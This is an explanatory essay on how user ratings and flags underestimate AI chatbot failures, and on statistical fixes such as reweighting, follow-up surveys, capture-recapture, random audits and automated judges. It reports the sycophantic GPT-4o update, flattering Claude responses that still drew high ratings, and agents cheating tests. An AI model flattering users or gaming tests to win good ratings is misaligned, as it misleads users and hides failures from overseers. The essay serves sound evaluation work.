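Users may be less likely to flag some failures than successes, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than the average of 79.8%. This held across topics, so higher ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

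If users are less likely to flag a failure than a success, even reviewers who read the flagged conversations will underestimate how often the system fails. Suppose 5% of conversations contain harmful flattery, and users flag 0.05% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Only 2.6% of flagged conversations would then contain harmful flattery, about half the true rate.

The share of positive ratings was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values. But the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs, and people who have just said they regret following Claude's advice are likely to give low ratings. The low share therefore may not show that users correct their ratings once harm becomes apparent.

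People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They had no reason to complain about beliefs they thought were true.

The results don't prove that users preferred the risky responses. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who confide in a chatbot might also give it high ratings whatever it says.

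Ratings matter more when developers use them for training, because a model can then learn to produce whatever users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a dubious belief, and generated 32 responses to each. Selecting the responses that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of risky responses much. The preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have limited how highly it scored flattery.

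### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal.

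In this kind of training, the training system scores the model's responses to a prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A model can get fewer thumbs-downs by making fewer mistakes or by giving answers that people are less inclined to criticise. The ratings alone don't distinguish between the two, so training on them could produce a model that, like the new one in the worked example, has more failures but fewer flags.

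OpenAI thought the new signal had probably helped weaken its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem. The episode is evidence that training on ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of this model's sycophancy came from the ratings.

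Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a product. The company looks at thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage in these tests, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

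A well-run A/B test makes the two groups of users similar, so a difference in ratings is unlikely to come from one group being more critical. But it can't correct for failures that users are less likely to notice or dislike in one version than in the other. Some of the harm could also take longer to develop than the test lasted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

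The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT gives the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What flags are good for

User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem that weekend. The company's own tests had missed it, partly because it had no test for sycophancy. Flags can reveal failures that developers haven't thought to look for, and OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style.

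Flags can also save a developer a lot of reading when looking for failures to study. In the example at the start of this section, someone who read 100 flagged conversations from the old model would find about 51 failures, compared with five in 100 random ones. In the BlenderBot results, crowdworkers judged disliked messages to be good much less often than other messages, which supports the idea that flagged responses are more likely to be bad.

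Flags can also show what bothers users. BlenderBot's users could give a reason for a thumbs-down, and they marked 1.04% of messages as nonsensical, 0.85% as off-topic and 0.1% as inappropriate. The developer can learn from these flags that irrelevant replies annoyed people, but not that inappropriate messages were the least important problem.

Dissatisfaction may also help predict whether people keep using a product. Programmers whose messages to Cider Chat were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use it in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, so other factors must have mattered much more.

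### How large is the bias in current products?

There is little published evidence on how far user flags misstate the failure rate of current AI products. Measuring this bias requires a random sample of conversations, a reliable check of which ones failed, and a record of which ones users flagged. The BlenderBot study comes closest, but its results may not apply to chatbots whose mistakes are harder to notice.

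The more recent studies each lack part of this information. Nam and colleagues know how often programmers rated Cider Chat but did not check whether its answers were correct. Sharma and colleagues report what share of ratings were positive but not what share of Claude conversations received one. They sampled about 43,000 rated interactions in nearly every month, so the share of conversations that were rated can't be worked out from the sample size. OpenAI published no rating figures in its accounts of the GPT-4o update.

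Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a live product whose satisfactory quality was 34% based on user ratings and 83% after correction. The corrected figure is itself an estimate, and their own tests used simulated feedback.

One obstacle is that reviewers would have to check a large number of conversations. If they examined 10,000 random conversations with the old model in the worked example, they would find about 500 failures, of which users would have flagged about ten. With so few flags, the reporting probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. In 10,000 conversations with the new model, they would find about 600 failures and six flags. A difference between ten flags and six could easily arise by chance, so the reviewers might not notice that users had become half as likely to report a failure.

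## Can the true failure rate be recovered from flagged conversations?

A developer cannot work out the failure rate from ratings alone, because the same ratings are consistent with very different failure rates. Reweighting by topic, one of several statistical corrections for people who don't respond, uses only data that developers already have, but it removes only part of the bias. To remove the rest, the developer needs either an assumption about how users behave or new information about the unrated conversations.

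Work on this problem usually estimates quality, meaning the share of conversations that users would call satisfactory if asked. If a failure is a conversation that leaves the user dissatisfied, the failure rate is 100% minus the quality. Even a perfect correction would therefore count a false answer as a success if the user was happy with it.

### Reweighting by topic

Users rate some kinds of conversation more often than others. Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 conversations about writing and 2,000 about coding, and programmers are ten times as likely to leave a rating:

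| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Quality | 90% | 50% |
| Share rated | 1% | 10% |
| Thumbs-ups | 72 | 100 |
| Thumbs-downs | 8 | 100 |

The true quality across all 10,000 conversations is 82%, but only 172 of the 280 ratings (61%) are positive. Coding accounts for a fifth of the conversations but 71% of the ratings, so it lowers the share of positive ratings.

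To correct this, the developer calculates the positive share of ratings within each topic and weights it by the topic's share of all conversations:

**0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%**

Developers can do this because software can sort the unrated conversations by topic without knowing which ones went well.

The correction is exact here only because satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same topic are equally likely to leave a rating. Now suppose that dissatisfied users are five times as likely to do so:

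| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups from satisfied users | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Thumbs-downs from dissatisfied users | 40 of 800 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Positive share of ratings | 64% | 17% |

The raw ratings are now 32% positive. Reweighting raises the estimate to 55%, still far below 82%, because the ratings within each topic are too negative.

Narrower topics help if they separate people with different habits, but frustrated users may be quicker to respond even within a topic as narrow as resetting a password. Morandi and Viswanathan, whose work on correcting user feedback supplied the password example, suggest checking whether the estimate changes as the topics get narrower. A change means something is wrong with the broader topics, but a stable estimate may still be wrong, because dissatisfied users could be five times as likely to respond in every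 topic, however narrow. Survey statisticians have the same problem, and *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out that respondents' data alone cannot test the assumption behind reweighting.

### Why the same ratings fit different failure rates

Take a chatbot with 1,000 conversations, 10 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs. To keep things simple, assume that satisfied users never press thumbs-down and dissatisfied users never press thumbs-up. Every row of this table produces those ratings, allowing for rounding:

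| Quality | Satisfactory conversations | Share given a thumbs-up | Unsatisfactory conversations | Share given a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 5% | 800 | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% | 500 | 8% |
| 90% | 900 | 1.1% | 100 | 40% |

If *N* is the number of conversations, *Q* the quality, *u* the share of satisfactory conversations that get a thumbs-up and *d* the share of unsatisfactory ones that get a thumbs-down, then:

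**thumbs-ups = N × Q × u**

**thumbs-downs = N × (1 − Q) × d**

The developer knows *N* and both counts but not *Q*, *u* or *d*, and two equations cannot fix three unknowns. Dividing the first equation by the second shows what is missing:

**Q / (1 − Q) = (thumbs-ups / thumbs-downs) × (d / u)**

The developer needs to know *d*/*u*, which is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to respond as satisfied users. If there is one thumbs-up for every four thumbs-downs, quality is 20% when *d*/*u* is 1, 50% when it is 4 and 90% when it is 36.

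At least 10 conversations were satisfactory and at least 40 were not, so the quality must be between 1% and 96%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a million conversations with the same proportions of ratings would give the same range.

Splitting the conversations by topic doesn't help either, since each topic adds two counts and three unknowns. The problem becomes solvable if *u* and *d* are the same in every topic, because two topics then give four counts and four unknowns. For example, two topics might have 1,000 conversations each, with 50% satisfactory in the first and 90% in the second, and users might rate 2% of satisfactory conversations and 8% of unsatisfactory ones. The first topic gets 10 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, and the second gets 18 and 8. Only one pair of response rates fits all four counts, and it gives the correct average quality of 70%. But if dissatisfied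 users in the second topic respond 16% of the time, its thumbs-downs rise to 16, and the same calculation gives 60% instead of 70%.

### A test with simulated users

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how well statistical models can get around this problem. They needed answers whose quality they knew, so they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI models' answers from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, so the true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%.

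They then hid the scores and simulated the users. Users had a 2% to 12% chance of rating a satisfactory answer, depending on the topic, and were up to ten times as likely to rate an unsatisfactory one. About 17% of answers received a rating, and users never pressed the wrong button.

| | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive ratings | 26% | |
| Reweighting by topic | 38% | |
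| Model with the same response rates in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Model with different response rates by topic and weak assumptions | 30% | 14–53% |
| Similar model with stronger assumptions about response rates | 55% | 38–72% |
| True quality | 62.5% | |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows have essentially the same structure and use the same ratings, but they differ in their priors, the assumptions an analyst makes about unknown quantities before looking at the data. For the more accurate model, Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that users rate roughly 7% of satisfactory answers and are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate an unsatisfactory one, with a wide margin around both figures. The improvement from 30% to 55% came from those assumptions.

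The formula for *Q* shows roughly how much depends on them. The raw ratings contained about 0.35 thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down. If all topics were alike, a ratio of 2.5 would give a quality of 47%, while a ratio of 1.4 would give 33% and a ratio of 4.6 would give 62%. Under Morandi and Viswanathan's prior, any ratio from 1.4 to 4.6 is unremarkable.

Their assumptions were also close to their simulation's settings. The 7% is the midpoint of the simulated range, and they say they calibrated it on the simulator. The ratio of 2.5 is not far from the simulated median of about 3.2. The test therefore shows that the model works when its assumptions are roughly right, but a company with real users has no simulation settings to check its assumptions against.

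The researchers also changed how much more readily dissatisfied users responded, while keeping the model's assumptions the same:

| Highest simulated ratio (d/u) | Error of raw ratings | Error of topic reweighting | Error of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

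When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the best model was five times as far from the truth as the raw ratings, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. (The paper's abstract puts the smallest error of the raw ratings at 25 points, but its table has 2.5.)

Morandi and Viswanathan also repeated the main test 50 times with different simulated users. The best model's interval contained the true quality every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. A simpler model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same topic were equally likely to respond, gave intervals only about 6 points wide, and all 50 missed the true quality. Yet in the main test the two models predicted the ratings almost equally well, so a developer choosing between them by that measure would have had little reason to prefer the better one.

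### Where could the missing ratio come from?

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers estimate *d*/*u* from their own feedback data. The number of thumbs-downs per thumbs-up in those data depends on both quality and users' habits. To separate the two, the researchers assume a quality of about 50%, in which case *d*/*u* equals that number.

But putting that value back into the formula gives a quality of 50% whatever the ratings were. The wide margins in their model let the estimate move away from 50%, but it still starts from a guess at the answer. The guess did little harm in their test, where the true quality was 62.5%.

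They reply that the guess doesn't need to be accurate. If there are two thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, any quality from 30% to 70% implies a ratio between 0.9 and 4.7, which is mostly within the range their prior allows, but a quality of 90% would imply a ratio of 18. They also recommend keeping the ratio fixed once it is set, so that later estimates can respond to changes in quality, but this works only while users' habits stay the same.

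Even the assumption that dissatisfied people respond more readily can be wrong. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on the rental site Airbnb, in which offering guests a coupon to leave a review produced extra reviews that were more negative on average. Guests who reviewed only when offered a coupon had apparently had worse stays than those who reviewed without one. AI users don't always respond mainly to complain either, since the ratings of Claude were mostly positive.

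The test has other limitations. It used GPT-4's scores in place of human judgments, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that AI judges have known biases, including one related to answer length. They also dropped 49% of the answers because their software could not assign the prompts to a topic. A developer who did the same would have no estimate for about half of the product's use. The simulated users also gave feedback at a far higher rate than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real products.

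Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of a real product whose quality was 34% according to ratings and 83% after correction. The example comes from an earlier filing, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which they say contains no public, reproducible test of the method. If all topics were alike, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones to explain the gap. With the assumed ratio of 2.5, the corrected quality would be 56%. Differences between topics could account for some of the gap between 56% and 83%.

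### Asking people who did not respond

Developers can avoid guessing the ratio by asking some of the users who flagged nothing. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* traces this method to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, who proposed following up a random sample of the people who had not answered a survey.

In the example with 10 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, 950 of the 1,000 conversations have no rating. The developer could choose 95 of these at random and ask the users whether the conversation was satisfactory. If all 95 reply, each reply represents ten unrated conversations:

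**quality = (10 + 950 × satisfactory share of follow-up sample) / 1,000**

If 19 of the 95 say yes, the estimate is 20%. If 49 do, it is 50%, and if 89 do, it is 90%. With such a small sample, chance could shift the result by up to about ten points in either direction, but the developer could still tell the three cases apart. It could not do that with voluntary ratings, however many it collected.

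The calculation works only if everyone in the sample replies. Suppose only 57 people reply and 53 of them are satisfied. The other 38 represent 380 conversations, so the quality could be from 54%, if all of those went badly, to 92%, if they all went well. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources to follow up unit nonrespondents* (2023) warns that a full response at this stage is not easy to achieve.

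*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a questionnaire sent to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania. The response rate was 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to a random sample of 1,300 nurses who had not replied, and 91% responded.

In California, 6.0% of the original respondents were men, compared with 10.6% of those in the follow-up, but both groups gave their hospitals the same average score, 2.18 on a four-point scale. In Pennsylvania, the hospital scores also matched, but the nurses who had not answered the original survey reported slightly more burnout.

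Having unusual raters therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's ratings are biased, or by how much. Programmers might leave most of the ratings and still be as satisfied as everyone else. The follow-up could also find a large bias in ratings from users who looked typical in every recorded respect.

AI developers would probably struggle to get replies from 91% of a sample, since users can close a pop-up without reading it. They could concentrate their follow-up on a random subsample of non-respondents, as the Canadian Social Survey did by telephone. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes this approach. But even if everyone replied, the survey would measure only satisfaction. To find mistakes that users miss, developers can instead have reviewers audit a random sample of conversations.

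### Comparing two sets of reports

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. A developer with two separate reporting channels can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of unreported failures.

Suppose users flag 200 failures, support staff receive emails about 150, and 30 failures appear in both lists. The staff therefore heard about 15% of the flagged failures. If they also heard about 15% of all failures, the total must be 150 / 0.15, or 1,000:

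**estimated failures = (failures in list A × failures in list B) / failures in both**

The two lists contain 320 different failures, so the estimate implies that another 680 went unreported. If the chatbot had 100,000 conversations, its failure rate would be 1%, compared with 0.32% from the reports alone.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a flagged failure is as likely as any other to produce an email. That is doubtful, because an obvious mistake is likely to attract both a flag and an email. Suppose a chatbot has 400 obvious failures and 1,600 subtle ones, and each channel picks up 40% of the obvious failures and 2.5% of the subtle ones. Each list then contains 200 failures, with 65 in both, and the formula gives a total of about 615 instead of the true 2,000.

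Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a document or program (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

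An experiment with AI agents shows how much independence between sources matters. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the software that collected the logs, then estimated how many actions the agents had taken. He excluded 23 runs because of technical problems, leaving 277. When he compared the logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 runs. When he compared two logs that had lost records in the same interruptions, the interval contained it in only 10 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The experiment counted actions, not failures, but a developer whose two channels both depend on users noticing a mistake has a similar problem, because both channels miss the mistakes that users don't notice.

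The method also fails if one channel passes reports to the other. If the company in the first example automatically forwarded another 60 flagged conversations to its support staff, the second list would grow to 210 and the overlap to 90. The estimate would fall from 1,000 to 467, although the chatbot had not improved. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, Kolomiiets (2026) decided against such an estimate for a database of aviation accidents because the lists that could have served as an independent check were already among its sources.

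Statisticians can try to allow for such links by adding more lists, but that requires further assumptions. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined lists of people in England with drug problems, drawn from treatment, arrest and probation records. The lists contained 192,551 people, including some whom one service had referred to another. Four models that matched the overlaps perfectly gave estimated totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000.

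As with ratings, a good fit to the observed reports doesn't show which assumption about the missing ones is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that researchers who can't justify an assumption for their data should not produce an estimate.

The developer also has to match records correctly between the two lists. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which compared reports of drug side effects with hospital records, lists this among the conditions for using the method, along with a shared definition of a case. If the developer matched only 20 of the 30 failures that appeared in both lists, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. This could easily happen if the developer had removed users' names from feedback to protect their privacy.

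No comparison of user reports can count failures that users never notice. If the chatbot had another 500 failures of that kind, neither list would include them and the estimate would still be 1,000.

A developer can make the channels independent by using a random sample as the second one, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts Based on Error-Prone Diagnostic Signals* (2022) explains. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of all conversations and find 100 failures, 20 of which users had flagged. Combined with the 200 flagged failures, this gives an estimate of 1,000 failures in total. But the developer doesn't need the flags for this estimate, because 100 failures in a tenth of the conversations imply about 1,000 in all of them.

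## How can a developer measure failures across all conversations?

The most direct way to measure the failure rate is a random audit, in which people check a random sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained. If they find 500 failures in 10,000 conversations, the failure rate is about 5%. This estimate doesn't depend on how readily users press the thumbs-down button. Liblit and colleagues applied the same principle when they sampled program runs at random.

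Chance still affects the result, since another 10,000 conversations might contain 480 failures or 530. For a failure rate *p* and a sample of *n* conversations, the 95% margin of error is about:

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

Here the margin of error is 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4.6% and 5.4%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of conversations, so a sample of 10,000 gives about as precise an estimate for a billion conversations as for a million. To halve the margin, reviewers have to check four times as many conversations.

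The formula assumes the sampled conversations are independent. If one customer's script sends the same request thousands of times and the chatbot always gets it wrong, those failures are not independent, and the real margin of error is wider.

A larger sample doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If the true failure rate is 5% and reviewers miss a fifth of failures, they will report 4% however many conversations they read. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. At five minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one full-time reviewer about five months, and a lawyer may need longer to check an explanation of a lease.

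### Failures too rare to find by chance

Suppose the reviewers are looking for something much rarer, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and find no cases in 10,000 conversations. The rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of containing such a failure, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the audit hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

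**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 conversations without a case, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. In a product with 100 million conversations a week, that would be 30,000 cases a week.

To rule out a rate of one in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million conversations and find no failures. At five minutes each, this would take 125 people a year. If they found one failure, the highest plausible rate would rise to about 1.6 in a million. The rule also requires reviewers to recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

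### What an automated judge adds and gets wrong

An automated judge, meaning a model or classifier that labels conversations as failures or not, can read far more conversations than people can. But when failures are rare, even a good judge can be wrong about most of the conversations it marks. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also raises a false alarm on 1% of successes:

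| | Conversations | Marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Successes | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The judge marks about 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true failure rate, and 92% of its marks are false alarms. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The standard formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

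**failure rate = (share marked − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)**

With these figures it gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%.

In practice the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from conversations that people have also labelled, and small mistakes in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal:

| False-alarm rate used in the formula | Corrected failure rate |
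|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.21% |
| 0.95% | 0.16% |
| 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.04% |
| 1.10% | Below zero |

To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 points, reviewers would have to check about 150,000 successful conversations. If they instead checked 150,000 random conversations without the judge, they would know the failure rate to within 0.02 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. The correction is much more useful for common failures. If 20% of conversations failed, using a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would change the result only from 20% to 19.9%.

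*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) complains that researchers typically publish the judge's raw figure with no margin of error. Two later papers describe how to combine a small set of conversations labelled by both experts and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the two sets to estimate the failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead tests whether the rate is below a chosen limit, by converting the limit into the share of conversations that the judge should mark:

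**limit for the judge = false-alarm rate + (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate) × limit for failures**

For the judge above, a 0.5% limit on the failure rate becomes a 1.445% limit on the share of conversations it marks as failures. The developer then needs evidence that this share is below 1.445%, with an allowance for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

A correction formula cannot recover the true failure rate if the judge marks no defects, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked AI agents carrying out transactions for real customers. In one batch, the judge marked no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge did mark defects, the paper estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% meant a true rate of 29% to 56%.

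The share of failures that a judge catches also depends on what information it is given. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested several judges on records of AI agents' work. A judge given only the outcome caught 34% of the cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while one that examined each step caught them all. A set of fixed rules caught none of these cases, but it caught every case in which an agent had given a tool an invented input.

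Those fixed rules would catch half of all failures if the two kinds were equally common, but only a fifth if wrong tools became four times as common as invented inputs. A developer who still assumed the rules caught half would then underestimate the failure rate. So the developer has to keep checking the judge against human labels as the product and its users change.

### When the correction makes the error worse

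The standard correction can also fail when a judge's mistakes depend on the structure of the conversation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared AI labels with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. In the human labels, the chance that a comment was toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level deeper in a reply thread, but in Claude Haiku 5.5's labels it rose by 0.93 points per level.

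The main cause of the error in the trend was the word "you". Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or variants such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's false alarms became more frequent there. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in a sample of threads, two thirds of the error disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the error larger.

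The correction divides a measured trend by the share of toxic comments flagged minus the false-alarm rate. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of the others, so the divisor is 0.46. The correction therefore turns a false rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02, more than doubling the trend it was supposed to fix. It enlarges any trend because it assumes that errors are equally common at every depth, in which case they could only make a real trend look weaker.

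The same formula works well for the overall rate. In one sample, Haiku flagged 22.3% of comments, and the correction reduces this to about 7.6%. People had judged 7.5% toxic, but a close match is expected because the error rates came from the same comments. The finding is a reason for caution about comparisons and trends more than about a single total.

A chatbot developer could run into the same problem when comparing short conversations with long ones. Suppose each kind makes up half of all use and 2% of both fail. The judge catches 80% of failures in both but raises more false alarms in long conversations:

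| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Share marked | 2.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 3.9% | 2% |

The corrected total is right, but long conversations appear to fail 39 times as often as short ones. If long conversations then grew to three quarters of all use, the same correction would give a total of 2.9%, falsely showing an increase. Measuring the judge's errors separately for short and long conversations would solve both problems, but the developer would think to do this only if they already suspected that length mattered.

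In a set of chatbot dialogues, Haiku did not flag messages more often because they contained "you", so this bias may not affect audits of chatbots. But close overall agreement with human labels wouldn't rule out other biases. Yue and Vance calculate that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (very high agreement) could still produce estimates ranging from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

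### Checking what the judge did not mark

Reviewers can avoid relying on the judge's error rates by checking random samples of both the marked and the unmarked conversations. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 conversations out of a million:

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Checked by reviewers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 200 (40%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| Estimated failures | 4,000 | 1,980 |

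The estimated total is 5,980 failures, or about 0.6% of conversations, and a third of them are in conversations that the judge did not mark. Reviewers who checked only the marked conversations would have excluded the false alarms but counted only 4,000 failures. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges a similar gap in its work on AI agents that cheat in tests. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported, but the agency warns that its tool may have missed others.

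Most of the uncertainty comes from the four failures found in the sample of unmarked conversations. Each represents 495 conversations, so if reviewers had found a fifth, or had wrongly counted one of the four, the estimated total would change by about 500. Finding four in 2,000 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.5%, or 540 to 5,060 failures among the unmarked conversations. The total could be from about 4,500 to 9,100. The sample of marked conversations adds much less uncertainty, about 430 failures in either direction.

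Even so, this is better than a plain random audit of the same size. Among 2,500 conversations drawn from the full million, reviewers would find only about 15 failures to study instead of 204, and the plausible range for the total number of failures would be roughly 3,400 to 9,900.

Yue and Vance show that if all conversations count equally and take equally long to check, the chance of checking one should be proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability that it is a failure. The square root is 0.49 for marked conversations and 0.045 for unmarked ones, so reviewers should be about 11 times as likely to check a marked conversation. In the example they are 25 times as likely. Under this rule, they would check 250 marked and 2,250 unmarked conversations, but this would reduce the uncertainty by only about 3%. The developer would gain more from a judge that missed fewer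 failures, or from checking many more unmarked conversations.

However the developer divides the sample, every conversation needs some chance of selection, and the developer must know that chance to weight each result correctly. A poor judge then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In Yue and Vance's method, reviewers choose at least a tenth of each main batch at random, in case the software labels some kinds of comment wrongly with high confidence. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

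User flags can replace the judge in the first stage. Reviewers would check a sample of flagged conversations and a sample of unflagged ones. With only 1,950 flags in a million conversations, as in the earlier example, nearly all the failures would be in the unflagged group, so flags would improve the estimate's precision very little.

### What developers have published

A random audit raises a privacy problem because it includes conversations that users haven't asked anyone to read. Flags largely avoid this problem, since a user who presses the thumbs-down button chooses to send the conversation to the developer.

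Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) was an early attempt to study a product's conversations without people reading them. Claude summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Clio discards groups that are too small, since these might identify someone. Anthropic designed it mainly to learn how people use Claude and to detect misuse. It is less suited to counting wrong answers, because a summary such as "Claude explained a lease clause" doesn't show whether the explanation was right.

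In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the weekly figures:

| | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

OpenAI had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier that month, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Counting messages instead of users makes a large difference here too. Signs of suicidal planning appeared among about twice as many users as signs of psychosis or mania, but in five times as many messages.

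These figures measure how often people were in a situation where a bad response could be dangerous, so they are closer to exposure than to failure rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. If half of the responses fell short before the update, 10% to 17.5% would still fall short after it, but if 5% fell short before, 1% to 1.75% would after.

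False alarms can also distort the measured rate of something this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had shown signs of psychosis or mania.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has used past conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They chose user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same judge to its real conversations to test the predictions.

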